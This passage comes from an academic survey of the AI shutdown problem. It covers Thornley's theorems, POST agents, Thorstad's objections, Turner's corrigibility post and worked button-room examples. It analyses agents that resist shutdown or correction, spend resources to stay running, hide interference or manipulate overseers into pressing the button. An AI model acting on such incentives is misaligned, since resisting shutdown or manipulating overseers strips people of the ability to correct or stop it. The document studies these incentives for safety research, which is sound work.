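Let $U_{\text{Leave}}$ be the lottery the agent expects if it chooses Leave and nobody presses the button, and $P_{\text{Leave}}$ the lottery if somebody does. Define the lotteries for Prevent and Press in the same way. Suppose the agent prefers one of the three $U$ lotteries to the matching $P$ lottery, for example $U_{\text{Prevent}}\succ P_{\text{Prevent}}$. Here $\succ$ means "strictly preferred to", and $\sim$ will mean "exactly as good as".

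1. The three $U$ lotteries differ only in what the agent did at the start. Because the agent is indifferent to attempted manipulation, it is indifferent between each trajectory in one lottery and its counterparts in the others. Moving probability between counterparts makes no difference, so the agent is indifferent between all three $U$ lotteries. The same argument covers the three $P$ lotteries.
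2. By transitivity, $U_{\text{Leave}}\sim U_{\text{Prevent}}\succ P_{\text{Prevent}}\sim P_{\text{Leave}}$, so the agent also prefers $U_{\text{Leave}}$ to $P_{\text{Leave}}$.
3. Since $f<g$, monotonicity gives
$$fP_{\text{Leave}}+(1-f)U_{\text{Leave}}\ \succ\ gP_{\text{Leave}}+(1-g)U_{\text{Leave}}.$$
4. By step 1, the agent can replace $P_{\text{Leave}}$ and $U_{\text{Leave}}$ on the left with $P_{\text{Prevent}}$ and $U_{\text{Prevent}}$ without changing how good the lottery is. By transitivity, it prefers the resulting lottery to the one on the right.
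5. By backward induction, these two lotteries are what the agent expects from Prevent and Leave, so it prefers Prevent. The same steps with $h$ in place of $g$ show that it prefers Prevent to Press. Menu-independence allows the comparisons to stand with all three actions available, so the agent reliably chooses Prevent.

If the agent instead prefers a $P$ lottery to the matching $U$ lottery, a symmetric argument shows that it reliably chooses Press.

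An agent that maximizes average reward, with a reward of 2 for being off and 3 for room B, scores Prevent at 2.9, Leave at 2.5 and Press at 2.1. The theorem also covers agents that don't maximize an expected score, if they meet the six conditions. The change in probability can be arbitrarily small. Similarly, an agent maximizing average reward breaks the button even if persuasion nearly always works.

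This works only if monotonicity concerns strict preferences. Thorstad states it with weak ones, but an agent that weakly prefers Prevent to Leave might be indifferent between them and choose either.

### Complete preferences and the knife edge

The first theorem applies only to agents that prefer a press or prefer no press, and it doesn't assume complete preferences. Thornley's second theorem is about how often an agent can avoid having such a preference. It keeps menu-independence and transitivity and adds completeness, which rules out preferential gaps. If such an agent lacks a preference between $X$ and $Y$, any option it prefers to one it also prefers to the other, and any option it ranks below one it also ranks below the other.

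The proof is short. Without preferential gaps, an agent that has no preference between $X$ and $Y$ is indifferent between them, so $X\sim Y$. If $X^+$ is better than $X$, then $X^+\succ X\sim Y$, and by transitivity $X^+\succ Y$. The other cases work the same way.

Thornley's example is an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short trajectory with a long one. The agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one, because if it were indifferent to two, it would have to be indifferent between those two, and it isn't. So it lacks a preference in at most 6 pairs and has one in at least 30. If it faced any of those 30 choices in a shutdown-influencing state, it would interfere with the button, either to cause shutdown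 or to prevent it.

In later work, Thornley calls the exact balance we would need a "knife edge". In the running example, an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between being off and being in room B will choose Prevent if the room improves at all, and Press if it gets any worse. This is the same problem as choosing $c$ when interference is free. Thornley acknowledges that a real agent could be useful without complete preferences. He needs only the weaker claim that an agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths.

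### What patience adds

Interference in a shutdown-influencing state uses no resources, but real interference takes time and energy. Thornley's third theorem concerns whether losing that time and energy would deter an agent. It assumes menu-independence, transitivity, completeness and Pareto indifference. The last of these means that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that have the same utility at every step and the same time of shutdown. The theorem does not use the first theorem's other four assumptions.

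It also assumes patience. Take a trajectory $T=\langle x,y\rangle$ with utility $x$ at an earlier step and $y$ at a later one. (Thornley allows any sequences of utilities before, between and after these two.) A patient agent will give up $e$ now for a large enough gain later, and will refuse an extra $e$ now if the later loss is large enough:

$$\langle x-e,\ y+ke\rangle\ \succ\ \langle x,y\rangle\ \succ\ \langle x+e,\ y-le\rangle.$$

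Compare $T$ with $S=\langle x,\text{shutdown}\rangle$, in which a press ends the trajectory before the agent gets $y$. By completeness, the agent prefers $T$, prefers $S$ or is indifferent between them. Unless it prefers $S$, it ranks $\langle x-e,y+ke\rangle$ above $S$, so it would accept a loss of $e$ now in order to stay on. Unless it prefers $T$, it ranks $S$ above $\langle x+e,y-le\rangle$, so it would turn down an extra $e$ now in order to be off later. An agent indifferent between $T$ and $S$ would do both, so exact indifference, which prevented interference when interfering required no sacrifice, does not prevent it here.

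Thornley's fact-finding agent is modestly patient. It prefers finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first, and it is indifferent between shutting down at the second step and surviving one more step without finding anything. It therefore prefers $\langle0,101,\text{shutdown}\rangle$ to $\langle50,\text{shutdown}\rangle$, which means it would give up all 50 facts at the first step to avoid shutdown at the second. More patient agents accept smaller values of $k$ and $l$, so the same later gain or loss justifies a larger $e$.

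By giving up $e$, the agent gets a better later step ($y+ke$ rather than $y$) as well as survival, so the theorem doesn't establish that the agent would give up $e$ merely to stay on. The theorem also concerns preferences between trajectories and doesn't guarantee that the agent ever gets the chance to make such a trade. Thornley therefore claims only that the theorem "suggests" a willingness to spend resources on the button.

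| | First theorem | Second theorem | Third theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu-independence and transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity, backward induction and both indifference conditions | Yes | No | No |
| Complete preferences | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto indifference and patience | No | No | Yes |
| Conclusion | An agent with a preference about the button acts on it. | A discriminating agent usually has such a preference. | A patient agent will in some cases make sacrifices for it. |

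### Which assumption to give up

The theorems apply only to agents that meet their conditions, and Thornley uses those conditions as a checklist. He argues that we can be sure an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button only if we are sure it violates at least one of them. So for each condition, we can ask whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and whether the violation would help. In his 2024 paper, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

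The obvious condition to give up is indifference to attempted manipulation, since we could train agents to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley doubts that we could tell whether this aversion was general enough. An agent that has learned not to block a person's way to the button might still hide its behavior, build a decoy button, or create versions of itself that ignore the button. The aversion might also be too weak to withstand an unusually good opportunity. Soares and colleagues object to penalties because the agent would still search for ways around them, and a system that searches for ways to harm its makers is badly designed even if the search fails. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element.

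Utility indifference violates menu-independence because the corrected score for being off depends on the best available room, so closing room B lowers it. The machinery and coin problems are the drawbacks of this approach. The third theorem does not apply to impatient agents, but any impatience also makes them less useful. Thornley thinks the question for impatient agents is whether people can always make interference require a larger sacrifice than the agent will accept.

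In *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson accept the theorems' second outcome and propose agents whose goal is to shut down. Such an agent would press its own button if it could reach it, so one that escaped human control would turn itself off. Soares and colleagues object that the agent might manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem isn't so serious. Their approach needs some way to keep the agent working, because an agent that can reach the button has no reason to do anything else.

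### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness. The condition in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has many preferences between trajectories that end in shutdown at the same time, and none between trajectories that end at different times. In the running example, it prefers room B to room A but has no preference between either room and being off, even if room B's reward rises from 3 to a million.

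Here "lacking a preference" between two options means choosing between them at random. Thornley compares the agent to someone who has no preference between pistachio ice cream and either mint or mint chocolate chip, but always takes mint chocolate chip over mint. To train this behavior, he and his co-authors give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and keep it from observing which lengths it chose before.

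An agent that chooses at random between staying on and shutting down would be no use to anyone who wants it to stop. Thornley replies that competent agents don't face that choice. Any real action leaves some chance, however small, of shutdown at every possible time, so each option is a lottery over the same set of trajectory lengths. He then argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone who likes every flavor on an ice cream shop's prize wheel equally won't bribe the server to rig the spin. Together with POST, this implies what he calls Neutrality, which means that if one option is at least as good as another for every possible length, and better for some length, the agent picks it regardless of how likely each length is.

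With interference costing 0.3 again and the off state worth 2, the running example gives:

| | If someone presses | If nobody presses | Average, weighted by the chance of a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Prevent | 2 | 2.7 | 2.63 |

An agent that maximizes the weighted average chooses Prevent. A neutral agent chooses Leave, because Leave is as good as Prevent if the button is pressed and better if it isn't. Thornley proves that neutral agents, under a further condition on choices between several options, never resist shutdown when resisting would make the outcome worse if the button isn't pressed. He thinks resisting almost always has this effect.

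The exceptions matter because they include the setting of the first theorem. In a shutdown-influencing state, Prevent has no disadvantage for the agent, so Neutrality doesn't favor Leave, and Thornley's conditions allow the agent to choose Prevent at random. Giving interference a slight disadvantage solves this, and even a weak trained aversion would be enough.

Other exceptions are harder to remove. An agent that wants paperclips might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it probably won't block them all by accident. An agent might also treat surviving after resisting shutdown as evidence that it is powerful, and so expect to make more paperclips if it resists and survives. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power,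 so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail. This reply is plausible, but it depends on what agents are likely to believe, which Neutrality alone doesn't guarantee.

### Will the gaps last?

A common argument is that capable agents will fill in their incomplete preferences because the gaps make them exploitable. Suppose a POST agent has a long trajectory with 3 facts. It has no preference between that and a short trajectory with 5 facts, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short trajectory and a long one with 2 facts, so it may swap again. After both swaps, it has 2 facts instead of 3 over the same length of time. Thornley cites Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 corrigibility paper, for the conclusion that agents would complete their preferences to prevent such losses.

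Thornley's answer is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. The agent can decide never to accept a long trajectory with fewer than 3 facts after giving up one with 3. Some philosophers call this irrational because it makes the agent's preferences depend on its past. Thornley replies that a designer needs to know only whether agents can do it, and they clearly can. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the more general argument that advanced AI systems will act like expected utility maximizers because they need to avoid exploitation.

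Thornley is right that the risk of exploitation gives an agent no compelling reason to complete its preferences. He also notes that POST agents have complete preferences in deployment, where all their options are lotteries over the same lengths, so there is less to exploit than the example suggests. But further training for some other purpose could still close the gaps in an agent's preferences, even if the agent has no reason to close them. The experimental support comes mainly from small agents in simple grid environments, and these agents don't reflect on their own preferences and can't rewrite them.

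### When someone asks

Thorstad accepts the first theorem but argues that it describes the wrong moment, because it concerns an agent's preferences when nobody has asked it to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog has one preference in general and a different one given the request. Thorstad therefore adds an earlier step at which a person can ask the agent to shut down.

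A shutdown request changes what the agent believes. Suppose that, once someone asks it to stop, the agent believes that staying on has a 10% chance of leading to a disaster worth −10. Staying on is then worth $0.9\times3-0.1\times10=1.7$, less than the 2 it gets from being off, so the agent prefers shutdown. This is consistent with the first theorem, which predicts that the agent will now choose Press.

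A request also changes what the trajectories contain. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish disobeying a request from complying with it, even if everything afterwards is the same. It therefore violates indifference to attempted manipulation, and the proof fails at step 1.

Both effects depend on the agent's values. A request to stop tells an agent that wants only paperclips what people want, but this doesn't affect the value of paperclips, so the agent would still prefer Prevent. Thorstad replies that the theorem's defenders must then argue that agents will care so little about human preferences that they would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning, which is a much stronger claim than that agents won't always do what we want. He is right that Thornley's theorems don't establish this. But Thornley intends his conditions as protection in case attempts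 to give agents good values fail, and Thorstad's dog is an animal whose values turned out well enough.

The off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues that Thorstad cites, formalizes Russell's case of an agent that is unsure what people value. Suppose an agent's plan is equally likely to be worth 3 or −5 to a person who knows which it is. On average, carrying out the plan is worth −1, switching off is worth 0, and letting the person decide is worth 1.5, because they will stop the plan if it is bad. So an agent that is unsure of its goal and trusts the person's judgment will defer to them. Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty about goals. An agent told to maximize people's internal satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and then resist attempts to stop it from drugging everyone. The programmers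 can correct its beliefs about what satisfies people, but not its definition of the goal.

### What neutrality costs

Thorstad's other objection is that POST makes agents worse at their work. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in a small grid, where stepping on a button makes the game longer. In Thorstad's example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button, and the longer game lets it collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. A neutral one picks a length at random and collects the best coins available for that length. It would still choose at random if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the number of coins collected, because it scores an agent only against the best possible result for the same length.

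Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer for not having paid. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a man won't pay for protection against a smashed windshield, and replies that the man is making a mistake because he prefers an intact windshield. A POST agent has no preference between a longer and a shorter trajectory, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This answers the charge of irrationality, but the people who wanted the coins still bear the loss.

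The loss may be smaller when someone wants the agent to keep running. POST allows an agent to prefer doing what the user asks, so it could recharge its battery because the user told it to, even though it has no preference for a longer trajectory. It would still do too little to stay on in cases the user hadn't foreseen.

Thornley's account of how neutral agents invest has another drawback. An agent can earn its user \$1 now, or \$0 now and \$3 at the next step if it is still running. Under his extended condition, Neutrality+, the agent adds up the value for each possible trajectory length without weighting by probability. If a dollar counts the same at either length, taking the dollar scores $1+1=2$ and investing scores $0+3=3$, so the agent invests. That is sensible if the chance of shutdown before the next step is 1%, as Thornley supposes. At 99%, the agent would still invest, although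 the user could expect 3 cents from it instead of a dollar. Designers can reduce the problem by training the agent to give less weight to longer trajectories, but they have to choose the weights before they know when they will want to shut it down.

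## One shutdown decision under both kinds of theorem

Once the running example includes a shutdown button, theorems that count reward functions and theorems based on axioms of rational preference both apply to the same decision. As before, the programmers press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if it tries to prevent a press and 0.9 if it tries to cause one. A press sends the agent to the off state permanently. Otherwise, the agent goes to the hub and then to its favorite room. The agent had one particular goal in the previous section, but here each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent maximizes average reward. The shares and counts for this example are original calculations, not results from either literature.

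### Why no agent leaves the button alone

Let $M$ be the reward of the best room. The three actions earn, per step in the long run,

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Prevent:}&\quad 0.1\,R(\varnothing)+0.9\,M\\ \text{Leave:}&\quad 0.5\,R(\varnothing)+0.5\,M\\ \text{Press:}&\quad 0.9\,R(\varnothing)+0.1\,M\end{aligned}$$

Prevent beats Leave by $0.4\,(M-R(\varnothing))$, and Leave beats Press by the same amount. So Prevent comes first and Press last if a room is better than being off, and the order reverses if being off is better. A room is best with probability $\tfrac34$, so three quarters of agents prevent a press and one quarter cause one. No agent leaves the button alone, because Leave is always in the middle.

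The long-run shares of time show why. Leaving the button alone and then choosing room $X$ gives an exact average of the two kinds of interference:

$$\tfrac12(\mathbf e_\varnothing+\mathbf e_X)=\tfrac12\big[(0.1\,\mathbf e_\varnothing+0.9\,\mathbf e_X)+(0.9\,\mathbf e_\varnothing+0.1\,\mathbf e_X)\big].$$

Leave is therefore dominated, like walking back and forth between two rooms, so no reward function on these six states makes Leave strictly best. The same is true for any other probabilities with $f<g<h$, since Leave is still a weighted average of the other two actions.

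Now suppose that either kind of interference lowers the agent's average reward by 0.1, whatever happens to the button. The agent prevents a press only if the best room beats the off state by more than 0.25, and causes one only if the off state wins by more than 0.25. With $d=0.25$,

$$\mathbb P(\text{Prevent})=\tfrac34-d+\tfrac{d^4}{4}\approx0.50,\qquad \mathbb P(\text{Press})=\tfrac{(1-d)^4}{4}\approx0.08.$$

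The other 42% leave the button alone because their preference, though strict, is too weak to justify the penalty. The penalty deters two thirds of the agents that would have caused a press but only one third of those that would have prevented one. The off state has to beat the best of three rooms, so it wins by an average of only 0.2, compared with 0.4 when a room wins.

A cost that the agent pays only once is different. To keep the sums simple, skip the hub and let the agent settle one step after its choice. All later steps together then have the weight of $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ present steps. Spread over them, a one-time cost $k$ amounts to $k\,\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$ per step. For $k=0.9$:

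| Discount rate | Cost per step | Prevent | Press | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 8% | 42% |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| 0.999 | 0.0009 | 75% | 25% | 0.4% |

The reward an agent loses by interfering stays the same, while the reward it can gain grows as it gives more weight to the future. An agent that maximizes average reward ignores a one-time loss. This agrees with Thornley's third theorem, on which more patient agents will sacrifice more. In the example, an agent whose best room beats the off state by 0.5 will give up as much as 1.8 in reward to prevent a press at $\gamma=0.9$, and as much as 19.8 at $\gamma=0.99$. To deter patient agents, designers would have to make interference cause a lasting loss.

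### Certain interference, uncertain direction

When interference carries no penalty, every agent in the example meets the six conditions of Thornley's first theorem. Ranking lotteries by expected score satisfies most of them. The agent is indifferent to attempted manipulation because rewards belong to states, and the hub is the same state whether or not the agent has interfered. Because the six rewards are all different, the agent has a strict preference between being off and its best room under each of the 720 rearrangements. The theorem therefore implies that all 720 agents interfere, but it does not determine how many do so in each direction. Counting them shows that 540 prevent a press and 180 cause one.

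Preventing a press and causing one call for different precautions. People who expect an agent to prevent a press would put the button out of its reach. If they expect it to cause one, they have to worry that it will misbehave until they switch it off. Someone who knows only that an agent meets the axioms and has a strict preference can be sure that it will interfere, but can't tell which precaution to take. Someone who knows only the count can't be certain what any one agent will do, but can bet that it will prevent a press. The odds are 3 to 1 only if all rearrangements are equally likely.

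The axioms also allow agents that don't interfere because they are exactly indifferent. These agents are rarer when goals distinguish outcomes more finely. If each reward takes one of $k$ equally likely values, the off state ties with the best room with probability $\tfrac1k$. With two possible values, half of all agents are indifferent, and with ten, one in ten is. This fits Thornley's second theorem, according to which agents that discriminate well enough to be useful are rarely indifferent.

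Corollary 6.14 doesn't cover the button example, because it requires two 1-cycles that the agent can reach with certainty, and here every action leaves some chance of ending up off and some chance of staying on. Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply to the two kinds of interference either, because swapping the off state with room A turns "Press, then A" into "Prevent, then A" but turns "Press, then B" into a mixture of A and B that no policy produces. Exchanging rewards directly still works. Whenever the off state has the highest reward, exchanging that reward with any room's leads an agent that would have caused a press to prevent one instead.

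In the first footnote of his 2025 paper, Thornley presents the axiomatic theorems as confirming Omohundro's and Bostrom's hypothesis that many goals give agents a reason to resist shutdown. He then refers readers to Turner and his co-authors for other theorems that suggest the same. Turner and his co-authors cite the 2015 corrigibility paper for the hypothesis that advanced agents will resist deactivation, not for its theorems.

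The footnote claims more than the axioms can support, since the axioms would also hold if every goal favored shutdown. But the paper's main text does give a reason to expect resistance in particular, because it points out that agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to be very useful. If the designers in the running example test all 720 agents and discard the 180 that head for the off state, every agent they keep will prevent a press. This is a better argument for resistance than the count, because it depends on what designers want from an agent and would still work if most rearrangements favored shutdown.

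### Shutdown as a loss by entailment

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, derives the direction without counting goals at all. The argument concerns goals that an agent can achieve only by operating for some time with its objective unchanged. For such a goal, Clark argues, shutdown before the end lowers attainment "by entailment". Let $X^*$ be what the agent would attain if nobody ever intervened, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the expected loss if so. The agent then expects to attain

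$$X^*-vL,$$

which falls as $v$ rises if $L$ is positive. For the coffee robot, $X^*$ and $L$ are both 1. It expects 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.9 if it prevents a press and 0.1 if it causes one.

The inference is valid, and Clark is right that Gallow's doubts about how to draw goals at random don't affect it. But the premise already determines whether the agent prefers to avoid a press. If the reward function gives 3 to the off state and 2 to the best room, then $L$ is $-1$ and the agent expects $2+v$, so it gains from a press. Clark's claim excludes this agent because it covers only cases where intervention carries a positive expected loss. It also excludes goals that an agent could delegate, or achieve by starting a process that no longer needs it. Finally, it excludes an agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes, even if the agent is certain of its goal, since interventions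 could then help it. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" once its conditions are attached.

So the entailment can't establish how many goals, or which agents' goals, meet the condition. This matters less for the tasks that people actually assign, because tasks like making coffee and repairing software take time, and being switched off halfway usually sets them back. For an agent with such a task, Clark's argument is more informative than the count, because it starts from the agent's actual goal instead of from rearrangements of that goal. Clark's argument is essentially Russell's remark about coffee with its conditions stated.

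Clark concedes that the argument gives the direction of an incentive but not its size. In the example with a lasting penalty of 0.1, 75% of agents prefer the best room to being off, but a third of those still leave the button alone.

### The premises side by side

| | Turner and colleagues' count | Thornley's first theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every reward function on a fixed set of states | Every agent that meets six conditions |
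| Environment | Finite, with at least two 1-cycles the agent can be sure of reaching | One state with three actions that change only the chance of a press |
| Probabilities | The true ones | The agent's own beliefs |
| Choice | The agent maximizes average reward | The agent never takes an action if it prefers another |
| Conclusion | In every orbit, at least as many goals favor avoiding shutdown as favor it | An agent with a strict preference about the press always interferes |
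| Direction | Against shutdown | Whichever way the preference points |

Adding ten rooms to the running example raises the count from 3:1 to 13:1, and removing two instead makes it 1:1. Neither change affects the first theorem, which needs only a preference between one pair of lotteries.

The theorems' different treatment of probabilities matters when an agent is mistaken. Suppose the agent believes it can reduce the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, but the button is out of its reach. The first theorem still predicts that an agent that prefers to stay on will try to prevent the press. In the MDP, all three actions lead to the same outcomes, so all three are optimal under every reward function.

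For imperfect agents, the count is more robust than the first theorem's certainty. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$, the off state is worth 2 and room B is worth 3. The agent prevents a press 47% of the time, leaves the button alone 32% of the time and causes a press 21% of the time. Because it sometimes takes actions that score worse, the first theorem's certainty no longer holds. But in 540 of 720 rearrangements, it is still more likely to prevent a press than to cause one.

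### Counting and coherence in one environment

Turner combined the two approaches in a 2021 forum post, *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*. VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, who proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if its preferences satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence (mixing two options with the same third one doesn't change their ranking). The post is about correction, in which people replace the agent's policy with another one instead of turning the agent off.

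The agent has ten steps and receives a reward only for the state it ends in. It starts in state B, and people are about to correct it. After the correction, every path leads to state A. If the agent disables the correction first, it can move freely between A, B and C. It can therefore end in A after a correction, or in A, B or C without one. If these four endings all have different rewards, accepting the correction is best in a quarter of the arrangements of those rewards, the same as with one off state and three rooms. If the reward depends only on the letter, A is best in a third of the arrangements, but the agent still has no reason to accept the correction, because it can disable it and go to A anyway.

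Turner then asks for an agent that accepts correction toward whichever letter people choose. He distinguishes strict corrigibility, in which no optimal policy disables the correction, from weak corrigibility, in which at least one optimal policy accepts it. There are two cases:

- The reward ignores whether a correction took place. Strict corrigibility is then impossible. Weak corrigibility toward all three letters requires the same reward for each, so the agent has no goal worth the name.
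- The reward is higher for every corrected ending than for every uncorrected one. The agent is then strictly corrigible toward all three letters. But if people had no plan to correct it and it could manipulate them into doing so, it would.

The first case resembles the problem of exact indifference in Thornley's second theorem. The second corresponds to his first theorem, with the agent seeking the intervention. According to Turner, this happens because a reward function fixes one ranking of final states, which doesn't change when the environment does. An agent that neither avoids nor seeks correction would need a ranking that does change.

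He also notes that the agent may be able to influence which correction it gets. The more the correction depends on the state of the world, the more likely some available correction is to suit the agent's original goal. Fewer goals then favor disabling the correction, and more goals favor steering people toward a convenient one.

In the comments, one reader objected that the proof works only for rewards that depend on the final state. A utility function over the whole sequence of states and actions could penalize disabling the correction, which the reader thought natural because corrigibility concerns an agent's methods rather than where it ends up. Turner had called such a penalty a hacky prohibition. The objection is correct. In Thornley's framework, trajectories already include actions, so the penalty violates indifference to attempted manipulation. The remaining question is whether designers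 can make an aversion to interfering general and strong enough.

Another comment describes a hallway where an agent should walk right when a switch is set to "R" and left when it is set to "L". If people keep changing the switch, the agent repeatedly passes the same spot. No fixed score for positions in the hallway can make each of these moves an improvement.

Turner's example of a partial escape is attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In a small test environment, the agent is switched off after two steps unless it reaches a particular tile. Preventing the shutdown greatly changes the agent's abilities, so the penalty can make it best to allow the shutdown, without giving the agent a general reason to shut itself down. If doing nothing would lead to a correction toward C instead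 of A, the penalty favors C.

Neither kind of theorem applies to this approach, because the penalty depends on what would happen by default. It therefore doesn't give each state a fixed reward that one could rearrange among states, and it doesn't rank outcomes independently of the situation. Turner does not consider it a solution, since it works only in a narrow range of cases.

In 2023 he added a note that called the post correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that reward usually works by updating a network during training and isn't the trained agent's goal, and that real policies aren't optimal. This criticism weakens the count more than the axioms. A count of reward functions is informative about trained agents only if their goals resemble reward functions, while Thornley's conditions concern whatever preferences an agent has after training.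 It is still unknown whether trained agents have preferences stable enough to meet those conditions.

### Trying each escape on the other theorem

Thorstad's Dreamland, which replaces the off state with a network of harmless states, weakens the case that most goals favor resisting shutdown. If pressing the shutdown button sends the agent to the 27-state Dreamland from earlier, 90% of agents cause the button to be pressed and 10% prevent it. Every agent still does one or the other, because the first theorem doesn't depend on how many states lie behind the button.

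Choosing the rewards has the same effect. If designers give the weight of 27 considered earlier to arrangements that favor the off state, nine in ten of their agents cause a press. If they always succeed in making the off state best, their agents always cause one. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem allows an agent to cause a press, but Thornley's doesn't. Agents that cause a press would also do no work.

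The first theorem does not apply to an agent that is averse to interfering. To allow for this aversion in the count of goals, suppose that interfering leaves a lasting mark, so that the rooms the agent reaches afterwards are separate states with their own independent rewards. The off state is the same either way. The value of Leave is then no longer an average of the values of the other two actions, and Leave is best for some goals. With uniform rewards, 64% of agents prevent a press, 12% cause one and 24% leave the button alone. Most agents still interfere because goals drawn at random favor the marked rooms as often as the unmarked ones, so designers would have to supply the aversion themselves.

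Incomplete preferences are beyond the reach of both. A POST agent prefers room B to room A but has no preference between either of them and being off. To represent this with a single utility function $u$, one would need

$$u(\varnothing)=u(\text A),\qquad u(\varnothing)=u(\text B),\qquad u(\text B)>u(\text A),$$

which is impossible. The count covers only reward functions, so this agent isn't in any orbit. The first theorem needs a preference about the press, which the agent doesn't have, and the other two need completeness. Clark's argument also assumes complete preferences and explicitly excludes agents like this one.

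Thornley's proposed training method for such agents is also outside the count's setting. Every MDP has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state, so an agent trained to optimality there may always make the same choice between two options, which is a preference by his behavioral definition. Training an agent to choose at random requires environments in which it can't always tell which state it is in, and Turner and colleagues leave such environments to future work.

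Neutrality keeps a POST agent away from the button only when interference lowers its reward, so it does not make the agent safe. If interference lowers reward by 0.1 whether or not a press follows, a POST agent always leaves the button alone, but only 42% of the agents that maximize average reward do. The two kinds of agent differ most when the best room is worth far more than being off, because a reward maximizer will then give up the most reward to prevent a press, while a POST agent will still give up none.
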